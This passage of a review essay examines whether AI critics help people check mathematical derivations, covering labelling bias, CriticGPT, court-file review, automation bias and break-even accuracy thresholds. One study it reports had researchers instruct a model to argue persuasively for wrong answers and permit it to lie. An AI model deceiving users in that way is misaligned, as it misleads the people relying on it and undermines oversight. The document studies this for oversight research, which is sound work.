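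They also found cases where the label was debatable. In a probability problem, the annotator had marked step 2, but the overcounting that caused the error began in step 1. In a problem about remainders, one step identified a false pattern and the next applied it, so either could count as the mistake. Tang and colleagues accepted flags up to one step away from the label. This is fairer to critics, but it also makes guessing easier. In a seven-step solution where every step is equally likely to be the labelled one, guessing any step except the first or last would succeed 43% of the time instead of 14%.

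Uncertainty about where an error occurs may explain part of a gap in the Hard2Verify results. GPT-5 found at least one error in 93.7% of the faulty solutions when it judged every step, but named the labelled step in only 62.7% of them when asked for the first error. Without reading the critiques, we can't tell how often it instead named a neighbouring step that was just as good a choice.

### Labels made with a critic's help

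After judges had graded several hundred proofs for the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing them comments from o4-mini, an OpenAI model. It summarised each proof and listed up to four possible issues, without giving a verdict. The researchers instructed it to include even uncertain issues, so judges had to expect false alarms. The judges reported that the comments made them much faster and better at detecting errors.

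Labellers who see the critic's output may find the errors it points out and miss the ones it doesn't, which can make the critic look better than it is. This doesn't happen if labellers work unaided and are just as likely to find an error whether or not the critic can. For example, suppose 100 faulty derivations have one error each, the critic finds 60 of the errors, and the labellers find 80. About 48 of those 80 will be errors the critic also finds, so its measured recall is 48/80, or 60%, which is correct.

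Now suppose labellers see the critic's comments, confirm all 60 errors it found, and catch half of the remaining 40. They again label 80 errors and miss 20, but the critic also missed all 20 of those, so its measured recall is now 60/80, or 75%. If a different critic found some of the 20 unlabelled errors, those finds would be counted as false alarms.

Dekoninck and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by comparing how often o4-mini's own verdicts agreed with the judges' before and after they introduced the comments. They found no significant difference and concluded that the comments had caused no bias. This is weak evidence, because during those four weeks the judges also gained experience and the team adjusted the mix of problems from day to day, adding harder ones when models did too well. As a precaution, the researchers left the comments out of experiments in which o4-mini selected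 the best of several proofs, since its influence on the labels could have made its selections look better than they were.

In the rest of the corpus, some of o4-mini's comments were on proofs it had written. In the test, its verdicts were right on 81.3% of its own proofs, a lower rate than for any other model's proofs, although the margins of error overlap. If its comments have the same weakness, they are least reliable on its own proofs.

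No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to label mathematical derivations with or without a model's suggestions. The closest is the before-and-after comparison in the Open Proof Corpus. In Hard2Verify, annotators could consult language models while labelling solutions, and Pandit and colleagues later tested language models on those same solutions. If an annotator asked GPT-5 about a difficult step and accepted a wrong answer, GPT-5 could later get credit for repeating it.

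Having two people label each derivation doesn't solve the problem if both see the same comments. The Open Proof Corpus's estimate of a 5% error rate assumes that judges make mistakes independently. But two judges could still agree 90.4% of the time if shared comments led both to the same wrong verdict on 5% of proofs and they made independent mistakes on the rest. Each judge would then be wrong on about 10% of proofs.

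At least one labeller should therefore work without seeing the critic's comments or the other person's label. A third person can then adjudicate disagreements by reading both sets of reasons, as the coordinator of the Open Proof Corpus did for its double-graded proofs. Alternatively, researchers can record a labeller's judgement before showing them the critic's comments, let them change it, and keep both versions. Comparing the two shows which errors people found only with help, and which correct judgements they gave up. Banning critics from labelling altogether could leave errors unnoticed, since OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT found errors in data that people had rated flawless.

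### Errors in the reference material

Blind labelling doesn't protect against a wrong reference solution, because every labeller sees the same one. In the work by Zheng and colleagues, annotators occasionally found no error in a solution whose final answer didn't match the reference. Either the annotators had missed something or the reference was wrong, and the researchers discarded these cases, which made up less than 1% of the total. Tang and colleagues used models to work out reference answers for a large collection of problems. People checked a sample of 100 and found that about 85% of the answers were right.

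Material written by experts can also contain errors. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Second reviews of these problems found errors that needed correcting. FrontierMath contains problems and answers rather than step labels, but labellers rely on the same kind of material when they use a reference solution to decide whether a step is right.

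## Whether critiques make people better at finding errors

Trials that give people an AI's comments on mathematics are few and small. In one, 32 people answered school examination questions while shown AI solutions and, in some cases, AI critiques of those solutions. In another, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition problems with and without the model's own explanation. Neither trial asked people to check a proof or gave them flags on individual steps, though other trials may exist. The closest evidence on that kind of checking comes from tasks involving summaries, code and court files.

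### Trials on mathematics

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. Participants answered the last and hardest multiple-choice questions from Chinese secondary-school mathematics examinations, and got fewer than half right on their own. A small and a large version of Qwen2.5 each wrote solutions, then critiques that compared two solutions and chose an answer, and then critiques that compared two of those critiques. Participants chose an answer after seeing different amounts of this material.

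| What people saw | Small model: people / model doing the same task | Minutes | Large model: people / model doing the same task | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.8% / 46.1% | 23.2 | 43.8% / 63.3% | 23.2 |
| Two AI solutions | 53.1% / 47.7% | 22.9 | 68.8% / 61.7% | 25.4 |
| Solutions and two AI critiques | 56.3% / 50.8% | 23.9 | 70.3% / 64.1% | 21.3 |
| Critiques of the critiques as well | 54.7% / not tested | 16.6 | 65.6% / not tested | 22.9 |

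Adding critiques to the solutions raised people's accuracy by 3.1 points with the small model and 1.6 points with the large one. Judging by the decimals, each percentage appears to come from 64 answers. If so, the gains are two more correct answers with the small model and one more with the large model, and either could easily be due to chance. People were 16% faster with the large model's critiques and 4% slower with the small model's. Adding another layer of critiques lowered accuracy with both models.

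People with critiques did about six points better than the model did with the same material. But they were already ahead by a similar margin when they had only the solutions, so the critiques can't be the reason for the lead.

The gains may have been small because the critiques rarely contained anything new. In a separate test without people, Wen and colleagues gave a mid-sized Qwen2.5 model two solutions to criticise. When both were right, it settled on the right answer 98% of the time, and when both were wrong, it did so 1% of the time. When only one was right, it chose correctly 56% of the time, not much better than chance.

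Critiques written by people helped more than the AI critiques. On easier questions from the same kind of examination, participants who saw two other participants' solutions got 82.5% right, and those who also saw two people's critiques got 90.6%. A simple vote among the answers they were shown would have scored 81.3%, so the readers must have weighed the arguments as well as counted answers. The easier questions may explain part of the difference between the human and AI critiques.

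These tasks all differ somewhat from proof checking, because participants had to pick the right option, which they could do by solving the problem themselves, and didn't have to say which step of a solution was wrong.

The undergraduates in the other experiment did slightly worse when they saw the model's worked justification along with its answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) showed each student eight answers alone and eight with the justification. Half of the 40 answers in the pool were wrong, and the errors were the model's own. Students judged 83.6% correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification, a difference of four judgements out of 152 in each condition.

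This result suggests that text about a solution helps only if it contains something the reader wouldn't have worked out anyway. These students were already good at judging the answers alone, perhaps because they could solve many of the problems. The result doesn't show that critiques are useless, because a justification is written to support an answer, while a critique is written to find what is wrong with it.

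Zhu and colleagues then used language models in place of human readers to find out what makes a justification easier to check. Changing the style made no difference, and neither did adding more accurate expressions of confidence. On mathematics, it helped to compare a solution with others by the same model and rewrite it to show the inconsistencies. This gives the reader evidence that wasn't in the original text, as a counterexample in a critique does.

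### Grading student proofs

Teaching assistants check many derivations, so grading is an obvious place to test a critic. Most research so far has compared the model's grades with human ones. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) is typical. It describes the model as decision support for an instructor, who has the final say, and compares the model's scores with human reference scores. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), which covers calculus quizzes from nearly 800 students at UC Irvine, concludes that AI substantially reduces manual grading effort. It evaluated the system using human reviews, student feedback, and comparisons with teaching assistants' grades. These can show whether the grades are reasonable, but measuring the effect on effort requires comparing graders working with and without the system.

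In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied actual proofs, using 30 student submissions to a five-part problem in an undergraduate computer science course. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each graded every submission separately. The two human graders chose the same quality category 87% of the time. The system agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%.

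When the human graders disagreed with each other, often one of them had missed an error. When the model disagreed with a person, it had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the person did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip and for using a different method from the instructor's.

A critic could therefore help these graders by pointing out errors they had overlooked, as long as the graders still decided the grade. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it, since nobody in their experiment could see the model's output while grading.

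Thirteen other teaching assistants ranked written feedback without knowing who had written it. Where both human graders had left feedback, the assistants ranked the model's first in 28 of 81 cases, ahead of the graduate assistants' (25), the undergraduates' (15) and the option of writing their own (13). Where neither human grader had written anything, they preferred to write their own in 60 of 112 cases. Many of those submissions had little wrong with them, and the assistants complained that the model wrote too much about correct work.

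The Open Proof Corpus is the closest example of experts checking proofs with a critic's list of possible errors, but the gains Dekoninck and colleagues describe are based on the judges' impressions rather than measurements.

### Summaries and code, 2022 to 2024

Two experiments at OpenAI gave the first substantial evidence that critics can help people find errors. The experiments are dated, because their critics were far weaker than the models of 2026, but they are still useful because the researchers planted some of the errors and so knew what people should have found.

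In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries that answered questions about a text, such as what a story's setting was. The texts ran to almost 3,000 words. Each question had three summaries, one by a model, one by a person doing their best, and one by the same person with a deliberately hidden flaw. Six reviewers worked on each question, and each saw one of the summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model. Reviewers could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it.

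Assisted reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided reviewers. They also reported more natural flaws. When reviewing summaries written by the model, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unaided reviewers.

To check whether reviewers might have been accepting bad critiques along with good ones, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge every objection. They considered nearly the same share valid in both conditions, 73% of the objections reviewers made without assistance and 71% of those made with it. With assistance, the number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Because reviewers made more objections overall, these figures imply that invalid objections also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

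Reviewers spent about as long on each summary with help as without it, or slightly longer because they had more flaws to write down. The time per flaw therefore fell. The experiment compared assisted reviewers only with unaided ones, so it can't show whether reviewers improved on the critic's own list of flaws. Assisted reviewers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on code that ChatGPT had written, and compared it with human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and usually spent about 50 minutes on each review. Some of the bugs were natural ones that another contractor had already noticed. Contractors planted the others and checked that a critic missed each one at least some of the time.

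CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and over 80% on planted ones. Preferences partly reflect style, as McAleese and colleagues point out, so the bug counts are better evidence. The researchers attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs.

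In the team condition, contractors began with CriticGPT's comments filled in. They often kept or deleted these comments, and less often added their own. Teams wrote much more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer bugs that didn't exist than CriticGPT did, but more than contractors alone.

The people in these teams therefore improved the critic's precision without noticeably improving its recall. This makes sense if they spent most of their effort deciding which comments to delete, because deleting a false alarm doesn't help find a bug the critic missed. A team that works this way on a derivation will miss most of the errors the critic misses.

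McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the example with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person re-rated flawless examples without a critique, the rating fell by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers only examples that CriticGPT had flagged. That selection explains some of the difference, and the critiques themselves may explain some of it too.

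The main results don't compare reviewing times with and without the critic. Later work moved from short pieces of code to competition proofs and, in a 2026 trial, to court files of about 55 pages.

### Court files checked one requirement at a time

In American debt-collection cases, the defendant often doesn't respond, and the court can then grant a default judgment for the company that bought the debt. Someone must first check that the file meets a list of legal requirements, for example that a sworn declaration supports the date of the last payment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes per case. Checking a long document against a list of requirements is more like checking the steps of a derivation than reviewing a summary is.

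In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on GPT-4.1 to help people review default judgments. For each part of a requirement, it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", gives a short explanation, and quotes the passages it relied on, with links to their pages. In derivation checking, the recommendation corresponds to a verdict on one step, and the explanation to a critique.

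The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. All the defects occurred naturally, and the correct labels came from a majority vote among three trained annotators. Each group completed 204 reviews, or 1,428 decisions across the seven requirements.

On average, assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and took 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less. Both differences were statistically significant. Over seven requirements, the time saved is about a minute and a half per case.

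| Requirement | Unaided accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Assistant alone | Amplification | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 1.17 | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 1.06 | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 1.88 | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 1.38 | 18% (not significant) |
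| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 3.00 | 7% (not significant) |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 2.00 | 30% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 0.17 | 24% |

The amplification multiplier measures how much of the assistant's advantage over unaided people shows up in their work when they use it:

amplification = (assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) / |assistant's accuracy − unaided accuracy|.

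The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so a multiplier of 1 means that assisted students matched the assistant. A multiplier above 1 means they did better than the assistant, and one below 1 means they did not get its full benefit. On the request requirement, the assistant was about three points better than unaided students, but students who used it improved by less than one point.

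The multiplier's highest value, 3.00, comes from dividing a gain of about six correct decisions in 204 by an advantage of about two, so one or two different decisions could change it greatly. The multiplier also doesn't measure whether people checked anything. A student who accepted every recommendation without opening the file would get a multiplier of exactly 1, and the values for the payment date and the balance are close to that.

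Across the seven requirements, assisted students averaged about 94% and the assistant alone about 93%, a difference that Worledge and colleagues didn't find statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the assistant helped the students, but only weak evidence that assisted students did better than the assistant alone.

The researchers counted a case as over-reliance if the assistant was wrong, the assisted student followed it, and an unaided student reviewing the same case got the requirement right. They counted it as appropriate reliance if the assistant was right, the assisted student agreed, and the unaided student got the requirement wrong. Over-reliance occurred across the requirements but affected only a few cases in each, and students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Appropriate reliance was more common. The net gain from assistance was about 76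 correct decisions out of 1,428.

These counts compare different people. An assisted student who accepted a bad recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, even though the unaided student with that case did not. The counts are reasonable estimates for a group, but they can't identify over-trust in any one decision.

Most of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer correct files. For the payment date, the published precision and recall imply that unaided students wrongly rejected about 42 of the 204 files and missed three real defects, while assisted students wrongly rejected about 23 and missed one. The website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied, which might have disadvantaged the slower, unaided group, but this would cause wrong acceptances, so it can't explain the wrong rejections.

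Recall clearly improved on only one requirement, that requests match the complaint. Unaided students noticed 11 of the 18 mismatches, and assisted students noticed 17. The files contained so few defects that the other changes in recall amount to one or two cases each.

The students also had more time than court staff and a checklist that staff don't have, but they had none of the staff's experience. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could show whether reviewers become more or less careful as they get used to the assistant.

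### From court files to long derivations

The court study most directly supports the idea that faults take longer to find than to confirm. The assistant saved the most time on requirements where a reviewer has to search several pages for a fact such as a date or an address. It saved less time, and not significantly, on the chain of owners, which Worledge and colleagues say needs substantial additional reasoning.

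Checking a long derivation also involves searching for facts. A checker who reaches page 30 may need to know where the writer assumed that n is odd, or whether a constant is allowed to depend on n. A critic that quotes the relevant line from page 4 would save the checker that search, as the court assistant did, and the checker could confirm the quotation in seconds.

The fall in wrong rejections may also carry over to mathematical derivations. The mathematicians Weber studied often had to find their own reason for accepting a claim they had doubted. A critique that explains why a step holds could shorten that work. But a mistaken explanation could persuade the checker to accept a false step, since people asked to confirm a reason may not look for a counterexample.

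A flag is harder to confirm when its correctness depends on the rest of the argument. Suppose a proof takes a limit inside an integral at step 150, and the critic flags the step because this isn't always allowed. As a counterexample, it gives the functions fₙ that equal n for x between 0 and 1/n, and 0 elsewhere. Each fₙ has integral 1, but at every point the functions eventually become 0, so the integral of the limit is 0.

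The counterexample is correct, and a checker can verify it in a minute, but it shows only that the exchange can fail for some functions. The functions in the proof may satisfy a condition that rules out this failure, such as all being bounded by a single function with a finite integral. The writer may have proved such a bound at step 20 without mentioning it again, or it may follow from steps 20, 45 and 90 together. To decide whether the flag is a false alarm, the checker has to know what the proof has established so far, which can mean reading most of it.

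How hard it is to check a critic's flag depends on the kind of error alleged. A reader can confirm that a step is false with one counterexample that satisfies all the assumptions. To confirm that a step is never justified, the reader has to search all the earlier text, because the justification might be anywhere in it.

Errors can also be spread over several places. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short pieces of code. They did not study bugs spread across many lines, which they expected to be harder to find and explain. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, the two human graders agreed 93% of the time on the last part of the problem, which depended on earlier parts, but the model agreed with each of them only 33% of the time. This suggests that a critic's judgements may be least useful late in an argument, although the disagreements were partly about how strictly to mark mistakes.

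The people in these trials also differ from a referee. The law students and the Python contractors worked with a critic that was more accurate than they were, so they could do better by following its advice. An expert checking a proof in their own field may judge many of the steps better than the critic does. The critic would then help only by pointing out errors the expert had missed, and the expert would have to reject its advice more often.

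A court reviewer also knows in advance what to check, and is finished after deciding whether seven requirements are met. A proof has no such list, so a checker who investigates seven flags and dismisses them all still has to read every other step before accepting the proof. The critic can save most of the reading only when one of its flags identifies a real error.

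## Over-trust in the critic's verdict

A critic saves a checker time by suggesting where to look and what to conclude. If the suggestion is wrong, the checker may misjudge a derivation they would have judged correctly alone. An average can hide this loss behind gains on other derivations, so the most useful experiments report separately what people did when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

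Psychologists studied the same problem in aviation long before language models existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that half of the 80 volunteers had this aid. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

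The report *Automation* compares people's performance on the same events with and without an aid, and attributes some of their errors to the aid itself rather than to general carelessness. But it also found that people with the aid did modestly better on the events where the aid made no mistake.

### Omission, commission and distraction

Human-factors researchers distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the aid hasn't reported it. In a commission error, a person follows a report or recommendation that is wrong.

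An omission error occurs when the critic fails to flag a faulty step and the checker, seeing no flag, skims the step and misses the error too. A checker makes a commission error by rejecting a sound step because of a false alarm, or by accepting a faulty step because they believe the critic's mistaken explanation of why it holds.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured omission and commission errors among people using software that warns prescribers about dangerous prescriptions. Correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors, but significantly so in only one of three conditions. A missing flag from an AI critic may therefore do as much damage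 as a false one, and it leaves the checker without a specific claim to test.

A third possibility is that a flag on one step draws attention away from an error in another. Suppose x and y are real numbers, and step 3 of a derivation concludes from x² = y² that x = y. Step 7 divides by x² + 1, and the critic flags it as a possible division by zero. The checker sees that x² + 1 is always at least 1 and dismisses the flag. Having answered the critic's only objection, they accept the derivation. But step 3 is wrong, since x = 1 and y = −1 have the same square.

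Even a correct flag can distract the checker from an error the critic missed. Suppose step 3 contains such an error, and the critic flags only step 7, which divides by x when x might be zero. The checker confirms the error in step 7 and sends the derivation back. The author adds the case x = 0, the critic has no further objection, and the error in step 3 remains.

Distraction is hard to tell apart from omission, because the critic has missed the error in both cases. An experiment could separate them by giving people a derivation with an error in step 3 under three conditions: no critic, a critic that raises no flags, and a critic that flags only step 7. If people find the error less often in the third condition than in the second, the flag itself is causing them to miss it. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for mathematical derivations.

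### What people do when the model is wrong

The experiment closest to mathematics uses school arithmetic. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested Highlighted Chain of Thought, a method in which a model marks the facts in its worked answer and the places in the question they came from. In the study, 63 undergraduate and graduate students judged answers to arithmetic problems and reading-comprehension questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged ten answers, either with coloured highlights or with the highlights removed, and had up to two minutes for each.

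| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights took about a quarter less time and accepted more of the correct answers, 84.5% compared with 78.8% for students without them. However, they also accepted more of the wrong answers, 45.2% compared with 27.8%. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was 39 points with highlights and 51 without, so the highlights made students readier to accept any answer and worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

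Part of this difference may come from the scoring. If a student ran out of time, the researchers counted it as judging the answer wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on correct ones. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the average times are well below two minutes.

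Two of the wrong answers that students accepted resemble errors in a derivation. In one, a music festival costs 420, a youth club covers a fifth of the cost, and the organiser has 90. The model calculated the club's share, 84, but subtracted only the 90 and answered that 330 was missing. The correct answer is 246. The highlights marked the right facts, but the error was a missing subtraction, which left nothing on the page to highlight. The other question asked how many field goals a player kicked in the last quarter of a football game. The model highlighted two, left a third unmarked, and answered two. This is close to the case of steps 3 and 7, although students may simply have believed the answer.

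Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that wrong explanations could make people less accurate than guessing. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and tried to make them hard to verify. Some workers saw only the claim, some saw ten Wikipedia passages, some saw an explanation by an early version of ChatGPT that included its verdict, and two further groups saw other combinations.

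When the explanation was right, workers who read it were 87% accurate, compared with 79% for those with the passages and 61% for those with only the claim. When the explanation was wrong, workers who read it were 35% accurate, compared with 54% for those with the passages and 49% for those with only the claim. Workers took about a minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages.

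Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed a problem. Many said the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, even though some of the quotations or reasoning were wrong. A critique that quotes an earlier line of a proof could have the same effect. The quotation saves the checker a search, but it protects them only if they look up the line and check whether it supports the critic's point.

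The model in that experiment is long out of date. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with GPT-5-mini, using questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, people recruited online saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

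Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but the numbers alone don't establish it. People can lose accuracy only on questions they would have answered correctly alone, and this set contained few such questions. Someone who doesn't know the answer and copies a wrong one has made an error but hasn't given up a correct judgement. For the same reason, the lack of a measured loss in accuracy doesn't show that people resisted bad suggestions.

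The researchers found better evidence when they read individual responses. On tedious tasks, people used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking for themselves. They also fixed on the first of the two suggestions and discounted the second, even when it was right. If checkers treat a list of flags the same way, a false alarm at the top could lead them to miss a real error further down.

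### Whether people learn to distrust a bad critic

Checkers might notice after a while that a critic is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants answered 30 questions with two options each, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. On the first four questions, the model always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

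| Feedback on the first four questions | Fifth question | Switched to the model's answer, after four right | Switched, after four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | One the participant was unsure about | 95% | 61% |
| No | One the participant was unsure about | 90% | 89% |
| Yes | One the participant had right and was sure about | 67% | 21% |
| No | One the participant had right and was sure about | 38% | 48% |

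Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation became more sceptical of a bad assistant. Without that feedback, they followed an assistant about equally often whether it had been right four times or wrong four times. In the last row, the model was arguing against correct answers in which participants had reported about 95% confidence. The difference there between 38% and 48% was not significant.

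In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the bad assistant as wrong more often than the good one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but this did not change what they did on the fifth question. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, people switched to the model's answer in 83% of disagreements on the first question, before it had any track record.

Jones and colleagues also replaced the conversation with a single message that gave an answer and no reasons. The conversation and the message differ in roughly the way a critique differs from a bare verdict. On the fifth question of the third experiment, where the model was always wrong, 42% of participants switched after a conversation and 17% after a bare message. A wrong critique may therefore be more dangerous than a wrong bare verdict.

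But the arguments also helped people recognise when the model was right. On the first four questions, participants without feedback switched to a right answer 81% of the time after a conversation and to a wrong one 48% of the time. After bare messages, they switched to a right answer 25% of the time and to a wrong one 32%, so they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but it fits the idea that people can test a critique but not a bare verdict.

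People who check derivations seldom get prompt feedback. A referee who accepts a false proof may hear about it years later or never, and an annotator gets feedback only when the employer has planted a test question. Checkers can get some feedback on their own by substituting numbers into a proposed counterexample or redoing a calculation. By testing a few of a critic's flags this way early on, they could learn whether it deserves attention. They would learn much less about the errors it misses, because they would have to find those errors unaided.

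These experiments may overstate the danger, since the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. Developers usually ask a critic to be accurate, but it can still make mistakes and explain them just as fluently.

### The break-even point

Suppose the critic is right about a share q of the derivations in a batch. Let G be the accuracy people gain from it when it is right, and L the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. The average change is then

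qG − (1 − q)L,

which is positive when

q > L / (G + L).

If G is 0.15 and L is 0.30, assistance helps on average once the critic is right more than two thirds of the time. The experiments give very different thresholds.

| Comparison | Change when the model was right | Change when it was wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues: highlights against none | +5.7 points | −17.4 points | 75% |
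| Si and colleagues: explanation against claim alone | +26 points | −14 points | 35% |
| Si and colleagues: explanation against Wikipedia passages | +8 points | −19 points | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues: two suggestions against none | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (not significant) | No loss measured |

The two rows from Si and colleagues concern the same explanations. These would have been better than no help even if the model had usually been wrong, but to be better than source passages they had to be right 70% of the time. The model was right 78% of the time, and the explanations' average advantage over passages was about one point, which was not statistically significant, though they were much faster to read. A fair test of a critic therefore compares it with whatever else the checker could do in the same time, such as rereading the proof or asking a colleague.

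A threshold also explains why the same aid can help in some settings and hurt in others. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the effect of highlights on 17 collections of questions by combining the students' results with each model's accuracy. They found an average gain of 3.3 points, but a loss of about 2 points on SpartQA, a collection of questions about where objects are. With highlighting, the five models got 59% to 72% of the SpartQA questions right, which is below the 75% threshold. In the default-judgments experiment, where gains outweighed over-reliance, the assistant was right about 93% of the time.

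A critic that passes the threshold on average may still fail it on the derivations that matter most. For example, suppose the critic is right 95% of the time on 80 routine derivations and half the time on 20 hard ones. If G is 0.15 and L is 0.30 for both groups, using the critic raises accuracy by 12.75 points on the routine derivations and lowers it by 7.5 points on the hard ones, an average gain of 8.7 points over all 100. A study that reported only this average would support using the critic for the whole batch.

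The real split could be worse, because G and L are unlikely to be the same for every derivation. Checkers have little to gain on routine derivations that they can already judge. On a hard derivation, a wrong but plausible critique may be difficult to refute, so it could do more harm.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of language models that attempts open mathematical problems. The system's critic helped to stop wrong solutions on almost all problems. But it accepted one solution that human referees later rejected because the argument relied on a technical claim that the cited references did not prove. It also rejected every version of a solution to another problem, although the referees considered the result correct apart from minor revisions.

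The researchers then asked a different model, GPT-5.5-Pro, about the wrongly accepted solution. It partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions, which might have reassured a checker who wanted a second opinion. It recognised how much was missing only after the researchers showed it a human solution.

A useless critic can also meet the accuracy threshold when few derivations are faulty. If one in ten is faulty, a critic that approves everything is right 90% of the time. People who follow it may catch fewer errors even as their overall accuracy rises.

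The formula also weights every mistake equally. If losses matter k times as much as gains, the threshold becomes kL / (G + kL). With the same G and L and k = 5, the critic must be right more than 91% of the time. A journal might choose a high k for accepting a false theorem, while someone sorting practice solutions might not.

### Whether expertise protects

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. The clearest figures on how experience affects this bias come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct,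 to build trust. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a critic is wrong. Radiologists often can't, because rating a mammogram is partly a matter of judgement. Specialists should also immediately recognise some false alarms that may mislead a referee from a neighbouring field. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), for example, language models often mistake harmless notation for an error because they don't know a field's unwritten conventions.

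Mathematicians may also be hard to persuade. When Inglis and colleagues showed mathematicians a reason to reject an argument they had accepted, most kept their verdict. But the dispute was about a gap in the argument, and the reason was one other mathematicians had given. We can't infer from this how an expert would respond to a false objection, or whether they would read less carefully after a critic raised no objections.

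Confidence gives some protection. In all four of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who were surer of their first answer switched less often. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted best. But a checker can be confident without knowing the answer, and a confident checker will also be slower to accept a correct flag.

An expert can need a more reliable critic than a novice does. Suppose a novice's accuracy rises by 25 percentage points when the critic is right and falls by 20 when it is wrong. The critic then helps on average if it is right more than 44% of the time. An expert who is already 95% accurate can gain at most five points. If the expert gains four and loses ten, the critic must be right more than 71% of the time, even though the expert resists bad critiques better than the novice. This matters most for outright errors in short proofs, which experts rarely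 miss. They miss more in long proofs, so the possible gain there is larger.

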